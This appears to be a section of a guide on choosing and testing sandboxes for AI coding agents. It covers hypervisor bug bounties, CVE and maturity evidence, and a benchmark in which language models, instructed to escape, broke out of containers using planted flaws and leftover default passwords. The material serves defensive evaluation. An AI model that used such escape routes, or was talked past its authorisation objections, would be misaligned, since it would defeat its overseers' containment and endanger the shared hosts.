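A bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who demonstrate a flaw. Google (2024) launched one for KVM, called kvmCTF, in June 2024. It offers $250,000 for a full escape from a virtual machine, $100,000 for writing anywhere in the host's memory and $50,000 for reading anywhere in it. Lesser results earn $10,000 to $50,000. According to Dark Reading's *Google Opens $250K Bug Bounty Contest for VM Hypervisor*, only the first successful submission earns the reward, and flaws in the QEMU emulator don't count.

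Hyunwoo Kim's entry was Januscape, which SecurityWeek's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows VM Escape on Intel and AMD Systems* describes as a use-after-free vulnerability that could give an attacker full control of the host. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google paid the top reward.

The payout shows that an escape was possible and that $250,000, together with the recognition, was enough to persuade one expert to report it. A second case suggests that an attacker might spend far less than the reward to find such a flaw. In the autumn of 2026, the cloud company Vercel paid Paulos Yibelo its maximum bounty of $50,000 for a flaw, later named PwnEscape, that let a virtual machine attack its host. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that his team found it in three days with the help of an AI model that cost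 less than $700 to run.

The $700 understates the cost because it leaves out the researchers' time and every search that found nothing. The researchers chose where to look and checked the results, and turning the flaw into a full takeover took further work. Still, the model fees were less than a seventieth of the reward. The reward may be well below what a criminal would pay. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* quotes an engineer who thought the flaw would sell for $1 million on the underground market. He offered no evidence, but neither Vercel nor Google set its bounty by finding out what attackers would pay.

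A payout, like an audit, needs careful reading. Vercel's chief executive first announced PwnEscape as a flaw in KVM, but iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* explains that it was in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel, not in KVM or Firecracker. On Vercel's live systems, the researchers showed that a guest could read some of the host's memory. They achieved the full takeover only on their own machines, where they ran Firecracker as administrator and without its jailer, contrary to how it is meant to run. AWS said that its main computing services were not affected. The flaw was serious, but a team that uses the jailer can't tell from the demonstration how much harder the attack would be on its servers.

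An unclaimed bounty is even harder to interpret. When Dark Reading wrote about kvmCTF shortly after its launch, nobody had submitted anything, although the Januscape flaw had already been in the kernel for about 14 years. People may not have looked, or may have looked only at the code that most installations use. Someone could also have found a flaw and kept it secret or sold it elsewhere.

A bounty's rules can also exclude the flaw that matters. Google pays only for flaws in KVM itself, so PwnEscape apparently would not have qualified, even though it has the same result. A team should therefore compare a bounty's scope with its own inventory. A bounty that covers the whole product and has paid for several smaller findings is better evidence of regular scrutiny than a large prize that nobody has won.

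### SandboxEscapeBench

The evidence so far is about flaws in software. A team also needs to know whether an agent would find and use such a flaw. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, tried to measure this with a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench, described in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*.

The benchmark has 18 tasks. In each one, the researchers put a model in a container with one known weakness and told it to escape, but didn't tell it the weakness. To succeed, the model had to read a secret file outside the container. The container ran inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities, so a model that escaped was still confined. Four tasks involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the container's settings or the program that runs it, and six involve the kernel. An expert graded each task's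 difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long it would take a security professional, and two others checked the grades.

The first results came out in March 2026. Each model had five attempts at each task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The best models usually solved the tasks at grades 1 and 2, which mostly involve common configuration mistakes, such as giving a container control over Docker itself. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at grade 3. No model solved a task at grade 4 or 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

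Those results were out of date within two months, after the researchers tested newer models and rewrote the paper. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts. It failed in 14 of roughly 90 attempts, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped responding. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* gives only the early results and still describes the hardest tasks as unsolved.

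The comparison isn't quite fair, because the newer models had 100 million tokens for each attempt, forty times as many as the older ones. In the first round, success rose steadily with the budget, so some of the improvement probably came from the extra tokens. This makes little difference to a team, because an agent that works all night may also have a large budget. The team can learn little from the earlier failures at grades 4 and 5 about what such an agent could do.

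The researchers counted a crashed sandbox as a failed escape, reasoning that a crash would attract attention and end the agent's attempt. That is sensible for measuring escapes, but the crashes also matter. Some stopped the whole virtual machine, usually after an attack on its kernel. An ordinary container on a team's own server shares the host's kernel, so the same kind of crash there would stop every other job on the machine.

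A low score doesn't always mean that a model lacks the ability. GPT-5.2 scored 27 per cent overall, while the older GPT-5 scored 50 per cent. In 92 per cent of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget, often objecting that it had no authorisation. Claude Opus 4.5 never stopped early. The same model may produce a different result if a team removes such objections or an attacker persuades the agent that it has permission.

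The benchmark gives teams reason to expect that a capable agent trying to escape will find any common mistake in its container. It doesn't show how likely an escape is from a carefully configured sandbox, because Marchand and colleagues planted every weakness, used only known ones, ordered the models to escape and didn't monitor them. They also left out escapes through the virtual machine monitor, so the scores don't show that a microVM would hold. They recommend treating ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default, and cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which regards a virtual machine as the bare minimum and recommends restricting the container inside it as well.

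While the researchers were developing the benchmark, models found four unplanned ways to reach the secret file. Two of them used default login details that the researchers had left in the virtual machine. A team installing a sandbox for the first time could easily overlook a default password too, since specialists building a containment test did.

### Checks a buyer can run

A team can catch many mistakes of this kind without any attack code, just by trying things the sandbox should refuse. The team should use a test machine, dummy secrets and its own servers. For a hosted product, it should first read the provider's rules on security testing and stay within its own account.

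| What to try from inside the sandbox | Result the team wants |
|---|---|
| Read a dummy key stored in the programmer's home directory | The file is missing or access fails |
| Create a file outside the project, and edit a protected settings file inside it | Both attempts fail |
| Connect to a server the team owns that is not on the allowlist, by name and by number | No connection, and nothing in that server's log |
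| Look up an invented name under a domain the team owns | No query reaches the domain's name server |
| Look for Docker's control socket and for the device that gives access to KVM | Neither is there |
| Ask for the kernel version | In a microVM, a different kernel from the host's |
| Read the limits on memory and on the number of processes | A definite number for each |
| Leave a marker file, delete the sandbox and start another | The file is gone |

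The name lookup tests the route, described earlier, that an OpenAI agent used to reach an outside chatbot. Access to KVM from inside a virtual machine suggests that nested virtualization is on, and Januscape depended on that feature. Most teams can turn it off because few coding agents need to start their own virtual machines.

A refusal means little unless the team knows that the command would otherwise have worked. If the sandbox has no program for making network connections, every connection will fail, including the permitted ones. The team should therefore pair each check with one that should succeed, such as reading a file in the project or contacting a server on the allowlist. It should also confirm from outside the sandbox that the forbidden server was running during the test.

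Andronchik and Lokhmakov count an inconclusive result as neither a pass nor a failure, a rule that a buyer can copy. One of their checks compared the privileges of a process in the sandbox with those of a process on the host. In two of the products the privileges matched, but only because both processes were running as administrator with full privileges. The match did not show that anything had leaked, so they recorded it as inconclusive.

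Their work also shows how easily a check can give the wrong result. In an early version, they looked for a system-call filter on only the first of Cloud Hypervisor's threads (the parallel strands of work in a program), found none, and marked the product down. When they looked at all 33 threads, 32 had one. Another check, for details of the host's disks, gave different results on two runs because disks left over from earlier sandboxes were attached to the host during one of them. A team should run each check several times and keep the output.

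An escape test should also go no further than it needs to in order to show the problem. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Arrakis gave its guests access to KVM, they sent three harmless queries to confirm that the device was real, which was enough to report the problem. They deliberately didn't try to create a virtual machine with it, because that could have endangered the host.

A team with specialist staff can then run SandboxEscapeBench, whose code is public, on a copy of its own container settings. It should do this only in a disposable virtual machine with nothing valuable on it, since the agent may well escape the container and may crash the machine. The public tasks are also a poor test of the newest models, now that one model has solved them all. AISI keeps a private set for its own tests.

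The simple checks take seconds, so a script can run them each time a sandbox starts and cancel the job if any gives the wrong result. The team should repeat the full set on each new kind of machine, after every update to the engine, product or host kernel, and after any change to the settings, allowlist or standard image.

None of these checks would have revealed PwnEscape, and nothing a customer installs inside a virtual machine can fix it. The host needs a new kernel, which takes effect only after a restart. When a flaw like this becomes public, a team with its own servers should therefore check which kernel is running, not just which one is installed. A team with a hosted sandbox has to ask the provider when it restarted its hosts.

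## Judging the maturity of the project

The team depends on the software's maintainers to fix problems quickly and to tell it about the fixes. Vendors often describe this kind of support as "mature", which may mean only that the software is old. The team will learn more by breaking maturity into facts it can look up.

### Seven things to look up

| What to look up | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
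|---|---|---|
| Years in production | Ordinary use has exposed the commonest faults | The count may include years when hardly anyone used the software, or code that the maintainers have since replaced |
| Hostile use at a large operator | Strangers have had the chance and a motive to attack it | A customer's logo may stand for a brief trial, or for a company that runs only its own code |
| Maintainers and their employers | The project can survive a resignation or a company's change of plan | Inactive people stay on the list, and five colleagues can look like five independent maintainers |
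| Funding | Answering urgent reports is part of somebody's job | The money may go to new features and marketing |
| Release rhythm | Fixes have a regular way of reaching users | Frequent releases may contain only trivial changes |
| Private channel for reports | A finder can warn the maintainers without also warning attackers | A policy takes minutes to write, and nobody may be reading the inbox |
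| Published advisories | The maintainers admit to flaws and explain them | A project can shorten its list by fixing flaws quietly or by defining them narrowly |

Exposure to hostile code is better evidence of a sandbox's maturity than age. Most software in production runs code that its owner trusts, so years can pass without anyone testing the boundary. AWS uses Firecracker to run code from any paying customer of its Lambda service, and Google uses gVisor for customers' code in its own cloud. An escape could expose other customers' data, so both companies have a strong reason to find faults before attackers do. But their experience only partly applies to a team that downloads the same engine, because the team doesn't get the extra layers of protection that a large operator adds or the staff it has to install fixes.

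Popularity is a poor substitute for this kind of use. Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded 34,200 GitHub stars for Firecracker and 13,200 for runc in May 2026, although runc is older and Docker uses it by default.

Most of the other entries take an hour or two to check. The team can list the people who approved changes in the past year and look up who employs them. It can check whether the maintainers fix older release lines as well as the newest, since many users can't upgrade immediately. For the reporting channel, it should look for evidence that the maintainers reply, such as advisories that thank outsiders for reporting flaws.

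### What a count of CVEs can hide

A CVE count depends on how hard people have looked for flaws as well as on how good the code is, as libkrun's empty record showed. Maintainers can also keep the count low by fixing flaws without requesting CVEs.

A search can also return zero vulnerabilities for a project that has published some. Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked up five engines in OSV, a large public database of open-source vulnerabilities, and found nothing for four of them. They found published CVEs for three of those four elsewhere. However, OSV listed a runc advisory that had no CVE and that their search of the US government's database had missed. A team should therefore check at least two databases, as well as the project's own advisories. Counts can also change after a search. The researchers' count of Linux kernel CVEs for May 2025 rose from 28 to 86 in six weeks as late entries reached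 the database.

The number of recorded vulnerabilities also depends on what a project counts as one. In November 2025 runc published three CVEs for related errors, and its developers warned other container projects that they might have the same problem. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, reports that one of them, LXC, appeared to have similar bugs. LXC's policy is that a container is fundamentally insecure unless it uses user namespaces, a Linux feature that can make the container's administrator an ordinary user on the host, so escapes from other LXC containers don't count as security issues. The policy is reasonable and openly stated, but it means LXC's record has no entries for much the same mistake that added three to runc's.

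Severity scores need the same care. One Cloud Hypervisor flaw scores 7.2 in GitHub's advisory database and 9.1 in the official CVE record, although the same organisation supplied both scores. The two entries differ only on whether the attacker must already be on the machine. The runc flaws each scored 7.3, but Sarai calculated that score for runc itself and expected a much higher one for a system such as Docker that accepts commands over a network.

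A team learns more from reading a project's security advisories than from counting them. It should note what each flaw let an attacker do, whether the same kind of error keeps recurring, who found the flaw, and what the maintainers did besides fixing it.

### runc's record

By May 2026, runc was almost eleven years old and had 16 CVEs, 13 of which Andronchik and Lokhmakov classed as escapes. gVisor's only recorded escape dates from 2018, and its three most recent CVEs let confined code learn things about the host or gain privileges inside the sandbox. Two projects with similar CVE totals could also differ in how many are escapes, and that difference would matter far more to a team than the totals.

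runc's design explains much of its record. While it prepares a container, runc has extensive powers on the host, and it has to build the container's file system out of material that may be hostile. Part of that file system is /proc, a set of special files through which programs can read and change the kernel's settings. runc has to cover or lock the dangerous ones. If something in the container changes between the moment runc checks a file and the moment it uses it, runc may apply its powers to the wrong file. Programmers call this a race condition. gVisor and the microVMs rely much less on this kind of preparation, because the confined code then talks to a different kernel.

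All three flaws of November 2025 were of this kind. *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025), from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source cloud software, describes them all as ways to bypass runc's restrictions on writing to files in /proc. Two of the flaws affected every known version of runc and the third dated back to a test version of release 1.0, so all three went undetected through years of use on an enormous number of machines.

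One of these flaws should have been less of a surprise, because runc's developers knew that a more elaborate attack would get past their 2019 fix for an earlier form of it. Sarai, an engineer at the Linux company SUSE who works on runc, now calls that fix "fairly limited", and *USN-7851-1* (2025), a security notice for the Linux distribution Ubuntu, calls it incomplete. The developers had discussed the problem at conferences as future work, and a more thorough repair was under way when outside researchers reported the flaw. Publicly describing a weakness before repairing it gives attackers a hint, but a team that reads developers' talks and lists of open problems may also learn of the weakness years before it has a CVE.

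The developers handled the reports well. On 16 October they privately warned companies that ship runc, and on 5 November they published the flaws along with fixes for three release lines. While working on the fixes, they found a second way to exploit one of the flaws. They then checked every place where runc writes to a file, found no further dangerous cases, and began looking for a tool that could detect such errors automatically. They also contacted other container projects, and two of them, crun and youki, prepared fixes for similar flaws. The people credited with finding the flaws work for several companies, including Huawei, Docker and SUSE. Two of them found the same flaw independently, which suggests that people outside the core team regularly examine runc's code.

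The repair was difficult because it changed code deep inside runc. It took more than 20 patches, and early versions stopped some containers from starting. Sarai estimated the worst failure rate at about 3 per cent under a deliberately extreme load. He fixed that problem before the public release, but others remained. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-2* (2025) reports that two of its runc packages needed a further update on 24 November because the first had broken something. A team should expect such problems from an urgent fix to old code, and should have a quick test ready so that it doesn't have to choose between installing the fix untested and waiting for weeks.

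runc's history shows that its maintainers respond well and that its design makes one kind of mistake easy. How much this matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Sarai says the attacks only work when someone starts a container with specially chosen file system settings, for example from an untrusted image or build file. An agent that only runs commands in a container its team has prepared can't choose those settings. An agent that builds and starts containers as part of a project's tests may be able to, so its team should give more weight to runc's history.

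### Coordinated, fix-first and uncoordinated disclosure

Vendors and reviewers often quote the number of days a project takes to patch a flaw, usually counted from the date the flaw became public to the date of the fixed release. The meaning of this number depends on how the project discloses flaws.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainers privately, and they publish the flaw and the fix together. In fix-first disclosure, the maintainers put the fix in an ordinary release and the CVE follows, sometimes much later. In uncoordinated disclosure, someone publishes the flaw before a fix exists.

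runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor use coordinated disclosure. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the fix and the advisory came out on the same day for 15 of runc's 16 CVEs, all five of Firecracker's and all three of Cloud Hypervisor's. The days to patch are therefore zero, but they would also be zero if the maintainers had kept the flaw secret for a year while they worked on it. The exception is a runc flaw from 2023, which took 26 days. It was an old error that had crept back into the code, and information about the original was already public.

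gVisor uses fix-first disclosure, so its figures are negative.

| What the gVisor flaw concerned | First release with the fix | Days before the CVE |
|---|---|---|
| Mounted file systems | December 2023 | 165 |
| Special privileges attached to program files | March 2024 | 370 |
| Predictable port numbers for network connections | November 2023 | 445 |
| Weak random numbers in the network code | October 2023 | 458 |

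The figures measure how long after each fix the CVE was published, not how long the developers took to write the fix, so they don't show that gVisor's developers work more than a year faster than runc's. A team that installed each new gVisor release had all four fixes long before the CVEs appeared, while a team that waited for a CVE before updating was exposed the whole time. During that time, a scanner that compares installed versions with published CVEs would not have flagged the flaws, but anyone who read gVisor's public code changes closely could have worked out what the developers had fixed.

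The last two flaws in the table also show that gVisor's developers can leave an error partly fixed. Both came from random numbers that an outsider could predict. In April 2026, about two and a half years after the first fixes, a developer replaced the same weak generator in five more places. Andronchik and Lokhmakov advise users to watch for further CVEs of this kind.

Days to patch measures speed only in uncoordinated disclosure, when a flaw becomes public before the fix is ready. None of the engine flaws from the two years to May 2026 was disclosed that way, so the figure can't rank these engines. For coordinated disclosure, the time from the first private report to the release is a better measure, if the maintainers publish both dates. Sarai's advisory gives the date vendors received their warning, 20 days before publication, but not the date of the researchers' first report.

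Other software projects commonly fix a flaw before disclosing it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite a study of 312 flaws in Java software in which the fix came first in about 86 per cent of cases, although its authors cautioned against applying the result to other kinds of software.

The team's update routine should match how the project discloses flaws. With coordinated disclosure, attackers learn of a flaw on the same day as everyone else, so the team needs to hear about advisories at once and install the fix quickly. With fix-first disclosure, the team needs to install ordinary releases regularly, even when no flaw has been announced. The team should also decide in advance who can stop the agents if a flaw becomes public before there is a fix.

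### Whether a maturity score predicts security

Using a score is quicker than looking all this up for every component. Scorecard is a free tool that the Open Source Security Foundation launched in November 2020. According to *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022), it runs 18 automatic checks on a project's repository, scores each from 0 to 10, and combines the scores into a weighted average. A check that the foundation considers critical counts four times as much as a low-risk one. The checks include whether maintainers review changes before accepting them, whether the project has been active recently and whether it has a security policy.

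Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, tested the score on 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages. Packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities, about 0.5 more for each extra point, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. The relationship was weak. The score explained only 4 per cent of the variation in vulnerabilities between packages, and models that used the separate checks explained at most 12 per cent.

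This doesn't mean that good practices cause flaws. The packages were popular, averaging 72 million downloads over a year, and popular packages attract both more careful maintainers and more people looking for bugs. Every package in the sample also had at least one reported vulnerability, so the study could not show whether good practices help a package avoid vulnerabilities altogether.

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, tried again with 146,951 npm projects. They counted only vulnerabilities that were still open, included those in each project's dependencies, and adjusted for differences in age, size, downloads, contributors and number of dependencies. Higher scores were now associated with fewer vulnerabilities. They interpret their main estimate, a coefficient of −1.4, as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point. In their type of model, a coefficient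 normally describes a proportional change rather than a number of vulnerabilities, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. A second analysis, which compared high-scoring projects with similar low-scoring ones, also linked higher scores to fewer vulnerabilities.

The second analysis also found that the high-scoring projects took about 75 days longer to replace dependencies with known flaws, whereas the first model had suggested they were slightly quicker. Only about 22,000 projects had the necessary data, and the result varied between groups. Large, new and busy projects with high scores tended to be faster, while small, old ones tended to be slower.

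The main result may also be partly circular. One of Scorecard's 18 checks is for open vulnerabilities, and the overall score appears to include it. The researchers took their vulnerability count from that check or from closely related data. If the score does include the check, a project with many open vulnerabilities would score lower partly by definition. The data also come from a single moment, so they can't show whether the good practices came before the good results. Zahan and Williams acknowledge this limit and add that high-scoring projects may differ in ways they could not measure, such as money or expertise.

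Even a solid result for npm would be weak evidence about a sandbox. Most npm packages are libraries that nobody relies on to contain hostile code, and the 2025 study counted flaws in a project's dependencies along with those in its own code. A low count may therefore mean mainly that a project keeps its dependencies up to date, which is useful but doesn't show whether a sandbox can contain hostile code.

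Some checks are also easy to pass. In the version of Scorecard that Zahan and colleagues describe, a project passed the security policy check if it had a file with the right name. It passed the fuzzing check if it was listed in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. runc uses OSS-Fuzz but has only two harnesses there, and their names suggest that they test how runc reads user details and configuration data. Such a project could pass the fuzzing check while the code behind its worst flaws went untested. Scorecard records an inconclusive check as −1 and leaves it out of the average, so missing evidence doesn't lower the total.

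Scorecard's individual checks are still a good list of questions. If Scorecard reports that nobody reviews changes to an engine, the team should find out why. It shouldn't reject an engine just because its overall score is 6.5 and another's is 7.2.

### What CNCF's maturity levels require

Some foundations have people judge a project's maturity. CNCF has four levels, the lowest of which is called "sandbox", but the name has nothing to do with containing software.

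| CNCF level | What it means | Main evidence CNCF asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | An experiment that may fail or change drastically | An open licence and at least three maintainers from two or more employers |
| Incubating | A project that is settling down and gaining users | A security self-assessment, a passing OpenSSF Best Practices badge and at least three independent adopters, who may still be testing it |
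| Graduated | A stable project in wide production use | A security review by an outside party, regular releases, maintainers from at least two organisations and at least three independent adopters in production |
| Archived | An inactive project, or one that CNCF no longer recommends | None |

The step up from CNCF's sandbox level matters most. CNCF states that projects join the sandbox without due diligence, so a young product that advertises itself as a "CNCF project" may have shown little beyond its licence and a list of maintainers. To move up, a project must find five to seven adopters willing to give interviews. Members of CNCF's technical committee examine the evidence, the public has two weeks to comment, and two-thirds of the committee must vote in favour. CNCF says the process can take 5 to 15 months.

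Graduation from CNCF is decent evidence that a project will outlast any one maintainer and that its maintainers can handle a vulnerability report. *$PROJECT Graduation Due Diligence*, the form that CNCF's reviewers complete, covers who handles such reports and whether the project is tracking the lesser findings of its outside security review. But CNCF uses the same form for every project it hosts, including databases and monitoring tools, and the form has no question about whether hostile code can escape. The team still needs to read the outside review to see whether it covered the boundary that confines the agent.

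The absence of a CNCF level means even less. runc belongs to the Open Container Initiative, AWS manages Firecracker, and Google manages gVisor, so none of the three has a CNCF level. Under CNCF's rules, a project whose maintainers all work for one company can't enter even the lowest level, however many engineers that company assigns to it. The rule guards against the company losing interest. That risk may be small when the company's own business depends on the engine, and a team can reasonably prefer such an engine to a project maintained by three volunteers at three employers.

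### Deprecated software, lone maintainers and new projects

The macOS command sandbox-exec starts a program inside Seatbelt. Apple's manual page marks the command as deprecated, meaning Apple advises against using it and may remove it. Apple recommends App Sandbox instead, but that is designed for packaged applications that declare in advance what they need, so it doesn't suit an agent well when the agent has to run whatever commands a project requires. Developers of agent tools have therefore kept using Seatbelt.

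The label applies to the command, not to the mechanism underneath. Apple uses that mechanism to confine parts of macOS and the applications it sells, so it has good reason to repair flaws there. But outside developers have no promise that the command will keep working. Apple could remove it in an update, or change how it interprets a profile, without treating either as a fault. A team that relies on the command should repeat its checks after every macOS update and have a replacement ready, such as a Linux virtual machine, so that a broken update doesn't push someone into running the agent unconfined.

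A widely used project with one maintainer has different weaknesses. The maintainer may fall ill or lose interest, and then nobody can publish a fix. An attacker may also steal the maintainer's account or win their trust, as happened in the xz attack. Such projects are often dependencies of the engine. The runc repair, for instance, needed a lot of new work in filepath-securejoin, a library for handling file paths safely that Sarai kept under his own GitHub account. That doesn't prove he was its only maintainer, and it probably helped that one expert knew both runc and the library well. But a team that checked only how many people maintain runc would not have considered who maintains the library.

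The team should ask whether a second person can publish a release, who holds the signing keys, and whether any company depends on the project enough to take it over. Losing a maintainer is less serious if the software is small. A competent programmer could learn a 4,000-line utility in a week or two and maintain a repaired copy, but very few teams could do the same for a virtual machine monitor. If the team couldn't take over from a lone maintainer, it can help pay the maintainer to continue.

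A new project from an experienced security team has capable people but no history. Sigstore's creator, for example, now develops the agent sandbox nono. Evaluators can look at how the developers handled security reports in earlier projects, and can fairly expect better habits from them than from beginners. Even a first release can have signed builds, a private reporting channel, a design document that lists known gaps, and fuzzing that actually runs. Reputation is a poor excuse for leaving these out, because an experienced team knows why they matter.

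The developers' experience is no substitute for a record of attacks on this particular code, though. AWS has some of the most experienced engineers in the field, and Firecracker still had two serious CVEs in 2026, more than eight years after work on it began. For the first year or so, a team adopting a new sandbox could give it only work that involves no valuable keys, or run it inside a virtual machine that the team already trusts. When the first serious vulnerability is reported, the team can see whether the maintainers answer quickly, explain the cause and look for similar errors elsewhere, which it couldn't have learned from their backgrounds.

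## Choosing between established and newly written software

A team that has an older sandbox to use in the meantime can wait to see how a new sandbox's developers handle its first serious vulnerability. People who prefer older software usually argue that others have already found its worst flaws. People who prefer newer software argue that its developers could leave out unneeded features and choose a language that prevents common errors. Researchers have tested both arguments, mostly on operating systems, browsers and servers. Their results need some care when applied to sandboxes, but they are a better starting point than a general preference for old or new software.

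### Whether old code runs out of flaws

If software becomes more secure with age, the improvement should be visible in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. In *Milk or Wine?*, a 2006 study, Ozment and Schechter followed fifteen versions of OpenBSD over seven and a half years, starting with the May 1998 version. They collected 140 vulnerabilities and searched the old source by hand for the version that introduced each one, so that they could test whether people were running out of flaws to find in the original code.

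People reported 58 flaws in the original code during the first half of the study and 28 during the second, a larger drop than chance would explain. But it took at least 2.6 years for people to find half of the original flaws. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models and used the only one that fitted the data to estimate that people had found 68 per cent of the original flaws by the end. If that is right, about a third remained after seven and a half years, even though the developers had audited the operating system before the study began.

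The original code also had about as many flaws as its size would suggest. It made up at least 61 per cent of the last version and accounted for 62 per cent of all the flaws. The code added in the second version, which included the OpenSSL encryption library and a program for exchanging secret keys, had the highest density of flaws. Ozment and Schechter suspect that code with a security function attracts more people looking for holes. A new sandbox has a security function, so it will probably receive more reports of flaws than an ordinary new program of the same size.

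Rescorla's earlier analysis, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, was less encouraging. He could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for many years, and he saw no convincing decline in that rate for three of the four operating systems he examined. Ozment and Schechter object that his database didn't reliably record when each flaw entered the code. Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so a fall in reports may mean that they had lost interest.

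*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020, with 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 from the Firefox browser. The number of known flaws per line fell over time in both programs. The researchers acknowledge that some of the fall near the end is probably not real, because people have had less time to find flaws in the latest versions. The density of flaws in newly added code rose and fell without a clear trend, so OpenBSD's developers had not become reliably better at writing secure code after more than twenty years of practice. The improvement came mainly from repairing old code, and a new sandbox has not yet gone through that repair, even if its team is experienced.

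### How long a flaw survives

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, examined a much larger sample of 5,914 CVEs in eleven open-source projects written mainly in C or C++. They measured the time from the change that introduced each flaw to the change that fixed it. For most flaws, they had to estimate the date of introduction from the age of the lines the fix altered. The estimate for a single flaw can easily be wrong by two or three years, so only the averages are useful.

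| Project | Average lifetime of a flaw | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (browser) | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| QEMU (virtual machine monitor) | 4.8 years | 4.3 years |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| All CVEs in the study | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

The lifetimes of flaws roughly follow an exponential distribution, so a flaw that has survived for ten years is about as likely to be found in the next year as one introduced last week. Based on the overall average lifetime, that chance is about 22 per cent. Age therefore reduces the number of flaws, but the remaining ones are still not safe to ignore.

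This also gives a simple way to estimate what age is worth:

share of flaws remaining = e^(−age ÷ average lifetime)

In a post about Android, Google (2024) used this relationship to calculate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The lower figure uses the average vulnerability lifetime from Alexopoulos and colleagues, and the higher one uses the shorter lifetime of about 2.5 years that Google sees in Android and Chromium. Google did not check either figure by counting flaws in old and new code. With the lifetimes for Linux and QEMU, the two projects in the table that matter most to a sandbox, the same calculation gives a factor of just under three.

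The calculation also assumes that developers stop adding flaws. In Linux they haven't, and the average age of the flaws they fix has been rising. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that developers are adding flaws at least as fast as they remove them than that they are adding fewer and working through a backlog. If they were working through a backlog, recent flaws should have become rarer compared with old ones, changing the shape of the age distribution, but it stayed exponential. The researchers also found that the code containing vulnerabilities was younger on average than the rest of each project, which supports the case for old code, provided that the particular lines are old.

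A project's founding date is a poor measure of how established it is, because parts of its code may be much newer. For example, a twelve-year-old engine may have a network device that its developers rewrote last winter. A team can check the files that handle the agent's input with git blame, a command that gives the date of the last change to each line.

### The quiet period after a release

A new sandbox may go for months without a reported vulnerability, and its developers will mention this. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) measured how long this period lasted for 700 releases of 38 widely used programs, including operating systems, browsers and servers. The median time from a release to the first disclosure of an exploitable flaw in it was 110 days.

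In 62 per cent of releases, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. Chance would give about 50 per cent, so the effect is moderate, but the researchers had expected the opposite, because they assumed flaws would be easiest to find just after a release. They concluded that attackers need time to learn how a program works, and that their unfamiliarity protects it early on, whatever its quality.

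Clark and colleagues also found that 77 per cent of these first flaws were already present, unnoticed, in earlier versions of the same program. The quiet period before the first flaw was shorter, relative to the wait for the second, when the first flaw came from reused code, which attackers had already had time to study. The researchers therefore regard reuse as a security risk, contrary to the usual advice to build on proven components.

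The data don't fully support that conclusion. The study recorded when people disclosed flaws, not how many flaws each release contained, and reused code may have fewer left even if attackers find the next one sooner. The quiet period itself is more useful to a buyer. A new release of ordinary software typically goes about four months without a CVE, and a sandbox with few users may go much longer because nobody has studied it.

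In about a fifth of cases, a new version came out with a flaw that was already public. The same can happen when a new sandbox includes an old engine, so a team should check the engine's version even on the day the sandbox is released.

### What memory-safe languages prevent

The case for new code depends heavily on Google's experience with Android. Around 2019, Google began writing new Android code in memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. Memory errors made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024. The number of these errors also fell, even though most of the code was still in unsafe languages, because the unsafe code was getting older and developers were adding less of it. Google concluded that it did not need to rewrite all its old code. This supports keeping old C alongside new Rust, but not replacing a working C program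 just because of its language.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) gives Google's latest comparison of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Rust with those in C and C++. Developers had found one potential vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. Vander Stoep describes the difference as a reduction of more than a thousandfold.

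The evidence that Android's Rust code has a lower rate of vulnerabilities than its C and C++ code is convincing, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The Rust figure rests on a single flaw, a buffer overflow that Google fixed before release, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as one per million lines. The Rust code is also young, so people have had less time to find its flaws. The C and C++ figure may come from unusually weak code, because an earlier post by Google (2022) attributes a density above one per thousand lines to "many of" Android's C and C++ components and gives media software as an example. OpenBSD, also mostly C, had 6.6 reported vulnerabilities of all kinds per million lines in the study by Ozment and Schechter. The Rust figure is thousands of times lower than the one for Android's C and C++, but only about 33 times lower than OpenBSD's.

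Rust changes also seem to contain fewer ordinary mistakes. Vander Stoep reports that Google's developers reversed medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and spent about 25 per cent less time reviewing Rust. Many of the developers wrote in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer. Still, developers reverse changes for many reasons besides security.

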